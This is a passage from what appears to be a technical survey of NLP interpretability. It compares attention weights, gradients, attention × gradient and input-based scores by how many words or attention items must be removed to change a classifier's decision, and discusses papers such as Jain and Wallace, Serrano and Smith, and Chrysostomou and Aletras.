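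A ranking can still be good when its scores do not sum to the output. In the earlier example of $y = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the input × gradient scores sum to twice the output, yet each is correct, since setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1. Integrated gradients scores each input at one half, so its scores sum to the output but understate the effect of removing either input. Arora and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) that attribution methods satisfying conservation and a linearity condition can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes.

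In Ali and colleagues' own experiments, the rankings were less affected than the totals. They replaced every word with a placeholder, restored the words from the highest score down, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. On the SST-2 film-review dataset, the area was 0.664 for a random order, 0.712 for attention from the last layer and 0.847 for ordinary input × gradient. Holding only the attention weights constant raised the input × gradient result to 0.855, while holding only the normalization factor constant raised it to 0.907, consistent with the larger loss that the mathematics predicts for normalization. On IMDB, a dataset of longer reviews, ordinary input × gradient scored 0.920, and both corrections together raised it to 0.939.

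This experiment restores words instead of removing them, so it tests retained sets.

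## Experiments that erase items at the attention layer

In 2019 two pairs of researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a classifier's decisions. The dispute began when Jain and Wallace measured the correlation between two rankings of the words in each text, one by attention and the other by the size of input × gradient. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. With a recurrent encoder, the mean τ for each dataset and class was between 0.08 and 0.47. Leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a single word is removed, generally agreed better with gradients than with attention.

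Jain and Wallace also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the model's own but left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. They argued that a picture of the original weights therefore cannot show which word was responsible for the output.

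Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but rejected the argument based on alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without changing the trained part of the model that produces them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that a two-class model reduces an average IMDb film review of 179 tokens to a single number, which many different weightings will produce.

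With a linear layer, the margin is $\sum_i \alpha_i m_i$, so 179 weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for the margin and one for the sum of 1. The weights can therefore move in 177 independent directions without changing the output. Each alternative set of weights gives the items different products $\alpha_i m_i$ and possibly a different smallest removal set. Finding such alternatives doesn't show whether the original weights rank the items well for the original decision.

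Wiegreffe and Pinter found that giving every word equal attention barely hurt the classifier on two news datasets, so they excluded those datasets. For the others, they took the attention weights from a trained recurrent model and put them into a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. On IMDb, this classifier scored 0.905 on F1, a measure of accuracy, with the recurrent model's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a model trained to give the same outputs as the original with different attention. Attention weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task. But these tests compare one set of attention weights with another, so they don't show whether a gradient would rank the words better.

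### What a correlation leaves open

A low correlation between attention and gradients could mean that attention ranks inputs poorly, that gradients do, or that both do. Jain and Wallace themselves cautioned against treating gradients as the ground truth.

Kendall's τ also gives most of its weight to words that hardly matter. A 179-word review has 15,931 pairs of words, and fewer than 6% of them involve any of the top five. Two rankings could agree exactly on the five words whose removal changes the decision, order the rest at random, and have a τ close to zero. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) instead used Pearson's correlation, which depends more on the largest scores. Jain and Wallace had found a mean τ of 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other on the task of separating baseball posts from hockey posts. On the same task, the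 2020 paper reported a mean Pearson correlation of 0.72 with an ordinary recurrent model.

A high correlation can also be misleading. When Jain and Wallace used an encoder that processes each word separately, the mean τ rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Some of that agreement is automatic because the gradient score in such a model includes the attention weight as a factor.

### Twenty-four models and four rankings

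Serrano and Smith instead tested each ranking by counting the removals needed to change the model's decision. They used one dataset of questions sorted by topic and three of reviews sorted by rating.

| Dataset | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
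| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

For each of the four datasets, they trained six models. Three were hierarchical, with one attention layer that combines the words of each sentence and a final layer that combines the sentences. The other three were flat, with one attention layer over all the words. Each group had one model with a recurrent encoder, which reads the full sequence in both directions, one with a convolutional encoder, which mixes each item only with its close neighbours, and one with no encoder. In total, 16 of the 24 models had an encoder.

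Serrano and Smith erased items only at the final attention layer, so the items were sentences in the hierarchical models and words in the flat ones. The models classified between 45% and 76% of the test texts correctly. The analysis also included texts the models misclassified, because an explanation of a wrong decision can still be faithful.

The four rankings were a random order, attention, the attention gradient, and attention × gradient. The comparison excluded the texts whose class never changed and texts with a single item, which have only one possible order.

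In some of the remaining texts, the decision changes only when every attention weight is set to zero. Every ranking gets a flip fraction of 1 on these texts, so they make all four rankings look worse without helping to distinguish them.

### Erasing one item

Serrano and Smith first compared the item with the highest attention weight to another item chosen at random, erasing each one separately and measuring how much the class probabilities changed. The top item nearly always had the larger effect, and in the exceptions the two items tended to have similar weights. But even when the top item's weight exceeded the other's by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero. The difference grew noticeably only when the gap in weight was larger still.

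The formula for the average accounts for this. Erasing item $i$ and rescaling the other weights moves the averaged vector by

$$h'_\alpha - h_\alpha = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(h_\alpha - h_i)$$

The fraction is 0.67 when the weight is 0.4 and 9 when it is 0.9, so attention has a very large effect only near the top of its range. The term in brackets is the difference between the average and the item's hidden representation. If the two are equal, erasing the item changes nothing, however much attention it had.

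Decisions rarely changed. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the decision in about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer.

Erasing item $i$ changes the decision only when $\alpha_i m_i$ exceeds the margin $M$ against some rival class. Since $M$ is the sum of all the products, the other products must then add up to less than zero, which means the rest of the text already favours another class. In a review whose sentences mostly agree, no single sentence meets that condition, so the failure to find one is less surprising and is not a fault in the attention ranking.

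In all 24 models, erasing the top item by attention × gradient changed the decision more often than erasing the top item by attention. This fits the derivation, even though Serrano and Smith's score only approximates the optimal one when there are five or ten classes.

In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item ranked highest by gradient alone changed the decision less often than erasing the item ranked highest by attention, probably because an item with a high gradient can have very little attention.

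### Removing items until the decision changes

The gradient ranking did much better when more items were removed. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, it needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals than attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Attention often beat a random order, but in many cases it did far worse than the gradient or the product.

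The gradient ranking must therefore make up for its worse results on the first item in texts where both rankings need several removals. This is likely because it leaves items that oppose the decision until last, while the attention ranking is more likely to have removed one as removal continues. With two classes and no bias, counting the removed items that had a negative gradient would show how much of attention's disadvantage comes from removing opposing items and how much from removing items that have little effect either way.

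Serrano and Smith also added up the attention removed under each ranking by the time the decision changed. For most models, the distribution of this total was lower by about 0.25 or more for the gradient and product rankings than for the attention ranking. So the rankings differ on items with substantial weights, as well as on the many words that get almost no attention.

Ranking by attention × gradient often required slightly fewer removals than ranking by gradient alone, but not always. Ranking by the exact products $\alpha_i m_i$, computed against the right rival, could never have required more, so the exceptions must arise because Serrano and Smith's score averages over rivals and omits the biases.

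In the eight models without an encoder, attention generally did as well as the gradient or better, and the product still often needed the fewest removals. These models also needed far fewer removals overall, so the first item or two mattered most. Attention often ranks a better item first than the gradient does, which may explain why it did better here. Experiments that delete words from the input partly conflict with this result for encoders that do not mix words.

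### How encoders delay the change

The flat models with recurrent encoders often kept their decision until most of the words were erased. For some models and rankings, the median flip fraction was at or near 1. Serrano and Smith found this especially odd because a softmax usually gives a few words large weights and the remaining hundreds almost nothing, yet erasing the heavily weighted words often did not change the decision.

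They suspected that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words across the hidden representations of many others. Consistent with this, flat models with convolutional encoders, which mix each word with at most two neighbours on each side, changed their decisions much sooner, and flat models without an encoder changed sooner still. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was smaller in the hierarchical models, probably because a text has so few sentences that close neighbours make up much of it.

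Suppose a text has 100 words with equal attention, and each word counts as either +1 for the decision or −1 against it. If 60 words support the decision, even the best ranking needs 21 removals before the opposing words outnumber the rest. If an encoder spreads the evidence so that 95 of the 100 hidden representations support the decision, the minimum rises to 91. When a decision changes only after many removals, the reason may therefore be that no small set would change it, rather than that the ranking missed one.

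The models differed in more than contextualization. The flat models without an encoder were about 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than those with recurrent encoders, and their decisions were probably less certain, according to Serrano and Smith. Less certain decisions take fewer removals to change, even if the evidence is equally spread out. Removing items in random order also mostly worked better in the models without an encoder, which suggests that some of the improvement did not come from the rankings.

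Mohankumar and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect by keeping the recurrent encoder, an LSTM, and changing how similar its hidden representations were. They measured similarity by conicity, the average cosine between each representation in a text and the mean of them all, which is 1 if they all point in the same direction. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. If the representations are nearly the same, changing the attention weights hardly changes their weighted average.

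They tried two remedies. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden representation the part that points in the average direction of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary architecture but is trained with a penalty on high conicity. On IMDb, the Diversity LSTM reduced conicity from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%.

Using Serrano and Smith's erasure test, Mohankumar and colleagues found that on several datasets ordinary LSTMs changed their decisions only after many removals, while both modified models changed theirs much sooner under the attention ranking. But when the task was to decide whether two questions were paraphrases, changing the decision still took many removals, perhaps because the model needs most of both sentences. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its answer quickly, because it attended to the words of the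 answer and couldn't produce it without them.

The experiment supports the idea that similar hidden representations cause the decision to change late, since accuracy stayed roughly the same on most datasets. It gives weaker support for attention as a ranking, because the erasure test compared attention only with a random order. When representations are more diverse, more of them can oppose the decision, which could shrink the smallest removal set for every ranking. Without results for the gradient and the product, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better attention weights. Conicity is also an indirect measure of what matters for a decision, because two vectors can point in similar directions and still fall on opposite sides of the boundary between two classes.

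In the same study, the ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention on Yelp reviews to punctuation, which made up only 11.0% of the tokens. The Diversity LSTM reduced the share to 3.1%. A comma is unlikely to indicate whether someone liked a restaurant, but its hidden representation may summarize the sentence around it. Although erasing that representation can affect the decision, reporting "the comma" as the explanation would mislead a reader.

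### Sparse attention

Another way to reduce the number of items is to give most of them no attention. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, but an alternative called sparsemax sets many weights to zero. Erasing an item with zero weight at the attention layer has no effect, so sparsemax limits the size of the smallest removal set. If only six items have nonzero weights and a removal set exists, the smallest one contains at most five items.

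However, those items are still hidden representations. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) compared attention weights with the length of the gradient for the hidden representations and for the input words. The table gives the mean Kendall correlations on IMDb.

| Model | With hidden representations | With input words |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, softmax | 0.77 | 0.36 |
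| Recurrent, sparsemax | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.92 | 0.44 |

Sparse attention matched the importance of the hidden representations more closely but the importance of the words less closely. The first result partly follows from how the gradient is calculated. If the attention weights are held fixed, the gradient with respect to $h_i$ is $\alpha_i$ times a vector that is the same for every item, so its length is proportional to attention. The second result is more interesting, but it didn't hold in every case. On SST, a dataset of shorter film-review texts, sparsemax raised the recurrent model's correlation with the words from 0.25 to 0.45.

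Meister and colleagues also measured how many words influenced each hidden representation, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93 across their models and datasets, and sparse attention made little difference in most cases. Finding the few representations that a decision depends on therefore doesn't narrow the input down to a few words.

They also make a stronger claim, that sparser attention spreads importance over more of the input words. Their evidence is a negative correlation (−0.41 to −0.94) between this spread and a parameter that makes attention sparser as it increases. But a negative correlation would mean that the spread falls as attention gets sparser, so the numbers as printed contradict the claim. The weak link between hidden representations and words does not depend on this claim.

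More recently, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) applied sparsity to pretrained transformers by penalizing attention connections while keeping the original training loss the same. The computation for a task then concentrates in a few heads and connections. Sparsity in every layer could limit how a transformer combines information across words, because it does this through attention. A recurrent model with a sparse final attention layer can still combine that information freely in its encoder. The paper warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists the need to fine-tune an already trained language model as the main drawback of sparse attention training. A removal set found afterwards would explain the fine-tuned model, which may not make decisions the same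 way as the original.

### Changing attention by itself

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that attention weights alone can never provide a causal explanation. They use the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation, in which showing that one thing causes another requires a "surgical" intervention that changes the first while holding the other relevant causes fixed. They argue that attention does not allow such an intervention because the weights depend on the hidden representations and earlier layers. In their view, the experiments of Jain and Wallace and of Serrano and Smith therefore fail Woodward's test.

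The objection is strong against claims about words, because erasing an attention weight reproduces only part of the effect of changing a word. It is much weaker against claims about the attention layer, because erasing a weight leaves the encoder's output fixed and the later layers receive input only from the attention layer.

Attention weights must sum to 1, so erasing one item raises all the others, and Grimsley and colleagues would be right that nobody can change one weight alone. But as the derivation showed, this rescaling can't change which class the model predicts if it has one head and a linear final layer.

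Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to detached weights also applies here, because the trained model might never produce the altered weights for any real text. All the rankings are tested with the same kind of erasure, so this problem limits what a removal set can explain but doesn't favor attention or gradients.

### Limits of counting changed decisions

Serrano and Smith note that their measure considers only the class with the highest score. Someone might instead use attention to find the items that pushed the model towards any class, including those that counted against its final choice. Giving a large weight to an opposing item would be correct for that purpose, but removing the item would not help change the decision, so it would count against attention on their measure. Attention's poor results show that it is an inefficient way to change a decision, but it may still identify the words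 that influenced the model in either direction.

The measure also becomes less useful as the number of possible outputs grows. Serrano and Smith expected that in translation or language modelling almost any erasure might change the output. For example, a model choosing the next word might score "film" and "movie" almost equally, so erasing nearly any item would switch its choice. Every ranking would then need only one removal, and the test could not distinguish good rankings from bad ones. Serrano and Smith suggested finding another threshold for a meaningful change in the output but did not propose one.

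Their experiments also covered only the final attention layer, with one head and one averaged vector. They did not test multi-head attention or self-attention, which produces a separate average for each position, and they cautioned that attention in the lower layers of large models might work differently.

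## Experiments that delete words from the input

Deleting words from the input is a harder test of a ranking than erasing attention weights, because the encoder runs again on the shortened text, which can change the hidden representations of all the remaining words and the attention they get. To do well under deletion, a score has to be right about the word at a position as well as the hidden representation there, while erasure tests only the hidden representation.

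The encoder mixes information from different words, so the score of a word's representation is an unreliable substitute for the score of the word itself. In "not good", the representation of "good" may score highly because of "not".

The usual procedure ranks words only once, on the full text, so the ranking can also go out of date as words are deleted. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) gives an example from a transformer. In the original sentence, the attention weight from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. Deleting the word "is" made the two words neighbours and raised the weight to 0.12, while replacing "is" with an "unknown word" placeholder raised it only to 0.08.

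### The case for scoring words directly

Bastings and Filippova argue that anyone who wants to know which words mattered should compute a score at the input. Such a score typically accounts for the whole path from a word's vector to the output, including the word's effects on its neighbours' representations. An attention weight describes one step in the middle of that path, after information from different words has been mixed. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradient scores, because if those scores are good enough to be the standard, researchers could use them as the explanation.

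Attention weights take slightly less computation than gradients, because they are available after one forward run of the model, while a gradient also needs a backward run. Bastings and Filippova consider this difference too small to matter. A third option is word omission, a leave-one-out method that scores each word by how much the predicted class's probability falls without it. It needs one run for the full text and one for each word, so a 185-word review takes 186 runs.

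Their argument concerns raw attention and applies only partly to attention × gradient. The gradient in that product covers the path from the attention layer to the output, but neither factor covers the path from the words to the attention layer. If the argument is right, input scores should have the biggest advantage in models whose encoders mix a lot of information between words, and little or none in models that process each word separately.

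A score that covers the whole path can still be inaccurate, because a gradient can poorly estimate the effect of a change as large as a deletion. Bastings and Filippova ran no experiments and did not endorse any particular input score.

### Fifty combinations of model and dataset

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* provides much of the evidence on deletion. It covers five two-class tasks: the sentiment of short film-review texts (SST) and full reviews (IMDB), drug reactions in tweets (ADR), business versus world news (AG), and anemia in hospital discharge summaries (MIMIC). Texts average 20 to 34 words in SST, ADR and AG, 185 in IMDB, and 2,180 in MIMIC.

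The paper pairs each dataset with five encoders. The LSTM and GRU are recurrent, and the CNN mixes each word with up to three neighbours on each side. The MLP processes every word separately. BERT is a pretrained transformer that mixes words throughout the text. A single attention layer sits on top of each encoder and computes relevance scores with either a small neural network (additive attention) or a dot product.

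The table gives averages for the ordinary models. For the top word, a higher percentage is better.

| Measure | Attention type | Attention | Attention gradient | Attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip fraction | Additive | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Flip fraction | Dot-product | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Top word flips the decision | Additive | 8.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| Top word flips the decision | Dot-product | 5.4% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

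Attention × gradient ranks first in every row, as it mostly did when Serrano and Smith erased attention weights. Its lead over the gradient alone is much clearer when only the top word is deleted. With additive attention, deleting the product's top word changed 43% more decisions than deleting the gradient's, but the product's flip fraction was only 11% lower.

The encoders differ in the same way. These averages cover both types of attention.

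| Encoder | Flip fraction: attention | Gradient | Product | Top word: attention | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 6.2% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| GRU | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 6.2% | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| CNN | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 9.3% | 10.1% | 13.9% |
| MLP | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 8.0% | 9.8% | 13.7% |

Removing the word ranked highest by the product of attention and gradient changed 40% more decisions than removing the gradient's top word with the MLP, and 10% more with BERT. Measured by flip fraction, the fraction of words that must be removed before the decision changes, the product was clearly better than the gradient with the MLP but no better with BERT or the LSTM. So multiplying the gradient by attention helps most when removing very few words is enough to change the decision and when the encoder mixes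 little information between words.

Both results make sense. When the gradient ranking errs, it typically puts a word with negligible attention near the top. This wastes a deletion, which matters when one or two could have been enough. After many deletions, both rankings have removed most of the supporting words, so the order matters less. When the encoder mixes information heavily across words, each attention weight applies to a representation built from many words, so it is less informative about the word at that position.

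Even the product's sets are often too large to read as an explanation. Its mean flip fraction was 0.17 on IMDB, or about 31 words of an average review, and 0.10 on MIMIC, or about 220 words. Removing the top-ranked word alone changed 24.1% of decisions on the short SST texts and between 4.3% and 10.3% on the other four datasets. The flip fraction was highest on ADR, perhaps partly because deleting words from a tweet with no sign of a drug reaction cannot reveal evidence of one.

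### Changing the model to get smaller sets

The paper's own proposal is to train models with an extra factor. The attention layer multiplies each word's contribution by a learned number $s_i$ that depends on the word and ignores its context:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_i\, h_i$$

In the simplest version, Lin-TaSc, the model learns one new weight for each word in the vocabulary. This is meant to make the classifier rely less on mixed information, and accuracy stays about the same. With additive attention, the mean flip fraction falls from 0.32 to 0.17 for attention × gradient and from 0.36 to 0.21 for the gradient. Raw attention improves only from 0.44 to 0.39, and removing its top-ranked word changes 7.3% of decisions, down from 8.4%.

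The formula suggests that attention gains so little because its ranking omits the new factor $s_i$, which now partly determines how much each word contributes. The gradient and the product include this factor automatically, since the derivative of the class score with respect to $\alpha_i$ is now $s_i (w_c \cdot h_i)$.

### Input scores in the same models

The paper also tested input × gradient, integrated gradients and word omission. Its main comparison is between these three scores in ordinary models and attention × gradient in Lin-TaSc models. Attention × gradient does better in 40 of 50 cases, but the models differ as well as the scores, so we can't conclude from this which score ranks words better. An appendix also applies the three input scores to the Lin-TaSc models, which allows a fairer comparison.

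| Mean flip fraction over 50 cases | Ordinary models | Lin-TaSc models |
|---|---|---|
| Attention × gradient | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Input × gradient | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Word omission | 0.41 | 0.36 |

These are averages of the paper's published figures, so small differences may come from rounding. Attention × gradient beats integrated gradients by only 0.01 in the Lin-TaSc models and trails it in the ordinary models, so most of its apparent advantage came from changing the model.

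Breaking down the ordinary models by encoder is more informative.

| Encoder | Attention × gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients | Word omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| GRU | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| CNN | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| MLP | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

The results for the four smaller encoders are roughly what Bastings and Filippova's argument predicts. With recurrent encoders, which mix words across the whole text, both gradient-based input scores beat attention × gradient. With the CNN, the best two scores are nearly tied, and with the MLP, attention × gradient is best.

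BERT is an exception to this pattern because it mixes words heavily, yet input × gradient does far worse than attention × gradient, probably because of the normalization and attention effects derived earlier. On IMDB with additive attention, changing the decision using the input × gradient ranking required removing 5% of the words with the MLP and 69% with BERT, or 9 and 128 words in an average review. Integrated gradients required removing 43% in the same BERT model, so averaging the gradient along a path partly corrected the problem.

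Training also affects how well input × gradient performs. In the Lin-TaSc version of that BERT model, removing only 0.14 of the words, as ranked by this score, was enough to change the decision. A poor result for input × gradient may therefore be specific to one trained model and not apply to transformers in general.

### Why measuring each deletion isn't enough

Word omission directly measures the effect of deleting each word. With two classes, no other score can beat it at finding removal sets of one word. If deleting any single word flips the decision, then deleting the word that lowers the predicted class's probability most also flips it, and word omission ranks that word first.

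Larger sets are another matter. In a model that doesn't mix words, deleting one word changes the margin as erasure does, and the formula derived earlier gives the drop:

$$M - M_{\{i\}} = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(m_i - M)$$

The drop in the margin is positive only if the deleted word supports the decision more strongly than the average word does. Suppose the margin is 1 and a word has attention 0.3 and $m_i = 0.8$. The word supports the decision and contributes 0.24 of the total needed to change it. But deleting it alone raises the margin to 1.09, because its attention shifts to words that, on average, support the decision more strongly. Word omission therefore gives it a negative score and may rank it behind a word that opposes the decision.

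Attention × gradient scores the word's contribution and avoids this mistake, which may explain much of the difference between 0.17 and 0.36 with the MLP. The MLP models also nearly meet the conditions (two classes, no mixing and a linear final layer) under which attention × gradient finds a smallest removal set. In those models, 0.17 should therefore be near the best any ranking could do, apart from the effect of the bias, which the usual score leaves out.

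With BERT, word omission had the lowest average of the four scores. The gradient scores rely on linear estimates, which are poor for this model, while omission measures the encoder's full response to deleting one word.

### A conflict about models that do not mix words

When Serrano and Smith erased attention weights in models without an encoder, ranking by attention generally worked as well as ranking by gradient, or better. With the MLP, which also doesn't mix words, ranking by attention required deleting 0.41 of the text, about twice the 0.21 required when ranking by gradient. The switch from erasing weights to deleting words can't easily explain this difference, because the two are equivalent in a model that ignores both context and word order.

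The number of classes may partly explain the difference in results. Serrano and Smith's tasks had five or ten classes, so averaging over the rival classes could put the gradient ranking in the wrong order. The deletion experiments had only two classes, which removes this source of error from the gradient ranking but doesn't improve the attention ranking.

Opposing evidence could also matter more with two classes. When there is only one rival class, removing a word that supports it always makes the decision more secure. With ten classes, removing a word that supports one rival may help another, and the decision changes as soon as any of the nine rivals overtakes the chosen class. The results for the top word fit this explanation. With the MLP, removing the word ranked first by attention changed 8.0% of decisions, compared with 9.8% for the gradient, a much smaller gap than in the flip fractions.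 Attention seems to fall behind mostly later in the removal, when it has had more chances to remove opposing words.

The two papers also summarized their results differently. Serrano and Smith reported medians and counted the texts on which each ranking needed fewer removals, whereas the deletion results above are means. Suppose that ranking by attention requires removing 10% of the words in 65 texts out of 100 and all the words in the other 35, while ranking by gradient always requires removing 21%. Attention then needs fewer removals on most texts and has the lower median, but its mean is 41.5%, almost double the gradient's. Both papers could therefore be right about similar models.

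All three explanations are plausible, and published averages can't distinguish between them. A useful experiment would be to run the MLP models on the ten-class version of IMDB that Serrano and Smith used and report both means and counts. So far, only erasure experiments on tasks with many classes support the claim that attention is good enough in models without mixing.

### Attention inside a transformer

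The BERT results so far used an extra attention layer on top of the transformer. In *Enjoy the Salience*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) instead took attention from the transformer itself. These classifiers start the input with a special token and base the decision on its final representation, so they used the last layer's attention weights from that token to each word, averaged over the heads. They fine-tuned BERT for three tasks and two related models for the others, then deleted words in steps of 5% of the text. The table shows the mean flip fractions.

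| Ranking | SST | AG News | Evidence Inference | MultiRC | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Input × gradient | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Raw attention beats attention × gradient on three datasets, ties on one and loses on one. Input × gradient performs almost the same as a random order on SST and slightly worse than random on SemEval, a collection of tweets labelled by sentiment. No ranking does much better than random on MultiRC, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

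The rankings that tied on Evidence Inference may still differ. The dataset's medical trial abstracts average 363 words, so each step deletes about 18 words. A ranking that could flip the decision by deleting three words would score the same as one that needed to delete fifteen.

There are two plausible reasons why multiplying by the gradient stops helping, though the experiment doesn't test either. Inside a transformer, the attention output goes through further nonlinear operations, so the product is no longer an item's exact contribution to the class score but an estimate that may have the wrong size or sign. The last layer's attention also reflects only the final round of mixing.

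Which of the two scores does better also depends on how the model is trained. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained a second set of models with a penalty that pushed attention towards keywords. They selected the keywords with TextRank, which scores words by their connections to nearby words and doesn't use the class labels. On AG News, attention's flip fraction rose from 0.43 to 0.53, while that of attention × gradient fell slightly to 0.50. On MultiRC, attention instead improved from 0.40 to 0.19 and overtook the product, which scored 0.24. It would be hard to choose between the two scores for a new model from these results alone.

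It is also unclear which attention weights to use. Mylonas and colleagues considered 784 ways to turn the attention in BERT's 12 heads and 12 layers into one weight per word. Their test replaces one word at a time and gives credit when the model's probability moves in the direction that the word's score predicted, with more credit for words ranked near the top. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another, the usual average over heads and layers scored 0.246, lower than integrated gradients (0.277) and LIME (0.292). One fixed combination, which they selected using the same test, scored 0.453.

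Choosing the best combination separately for each text raised the score to 0.636. This score is inflated because the method tries hundreds of rankings on each text and keeps the one that scores highest on the reported measure. The fixed combination is stronger evidence that rankings based on a transformer's attention can differ greatly in quality.

### Does the top item push the right way?

If the top-ranked item opposes the model's decision, removing it does not help change that decision. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) checked how often explanations misidentify whether an item supports or opposes the decision. For each input, they removed the item with the largest absolute score. The probability of the predicted class should then fall if the score was positive and rise if it was negative. They counted a violation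 whenever the probability moved the other way.

One study tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets, including questions about images, where the items are image regions. It averaged the results over three kinds of removal: deleting the item, replacing it with a mask token (or zeros for an image region), and setting its attention weight to zero. The last kind erases the item at the attention layer, so the averages do not measure deletion alone.

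| Score | Ordinary attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

Attention weights are always positive, so a violation for attention occurs when removing the input with the highest weight makes the model more confident in its decision. This happened nearly a third of the time in ordinary models. Attention × gradient had the wrong sign in about one case in fourteen.

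Some of these violations involve weak supporters rather than opposing items, because removing a weak supporter can also raise the margin, as in the word omission example. A weak supporter still belongs in a removal set if the set has to be large. The violation rate therefore overstates how often attention ranks an opposing item first.

Liu and colleagues also separated the gradient's sign from its size. On Yelp reviews, attention alone had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying attention by only the gradient's sign lowered the rate to 16%, by only its size to 15%, and by the full gradient to 2%. On AG News, size helped more than sign, with rates of 7% and 18%, and the full product had the lowest rate at 3%.

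They conclude from this that explanations need to identify polarity, which is true but doesn't explain why size alone succeeds. An item with a large gradient has content that strongly affects the output, and in most texts the strongest content probably favours the predicted class. Size then helps by moving unimportant items down the ranking, even though it doesn't distinguish supporting items from opposing ones.

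Results for transformers were much worse, and input × gradient did no better than chance. The only transformers tested were two models that answer questions about images, so the task may account for some of the difference. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to ordinary attention models on Yelp and SST. Violations rose with depth for almost every method, which suggests that depth is at least part of the cause.

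A method that gets the polarity of its top item right can still rank the inputs poorly. Liu and colleagues also removed increasing shares of the top items, up to 90%, and measured the area under the model's performance curve, where a lower area means that performance fell faster. In ordinary models, attention × gradient (0.352) beat attention (0.422) and input × gradient (0.386), and came close to integrated gradients (0.345). In transformers, last-layer attention (0.477) beat last-layer attention × gradient (0.538), even though attention's top item had the wrong polarity far more often. Chrysostomou and Aletras found the same order on most of their datasets, with different models and tasks.

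A variant that combines attention × gradient across all layers did better than either, with an area of 0.451 and a violation rate of 21.2%. The product may therefore perform poorly in transformers partly because it is computed at only one layer.

### Reducing a vector to one number

Input × gradient gives one product for each number in the word's vector, and these products can be combined by taking their sum (the dot product), their mean or their length. In the earlier example, the word vector $(1, 2)$ and the gradient $(3, -4)$ give the products 3 and −8. Their mean is −2.5, and their length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.5$, which discards the sign. Ranking by the mean is the same as ranking by the dot product because every word vector has the same number of entries.

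Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the two versions on three tasks using a CNN, an LSTM and BERT. Their overall score averages five properties on a scale from 0 to 1. One is faithfulness, which they measured by masking words in steps of 10% and recording how the model's performance fell. The others include agreement with human annotators and consistency between similar models, so the overall score only partly reflects the effect of removing words.

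| Input × gradient in BERT | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (signed) | 0.364 | 0.432 | 0.307 |
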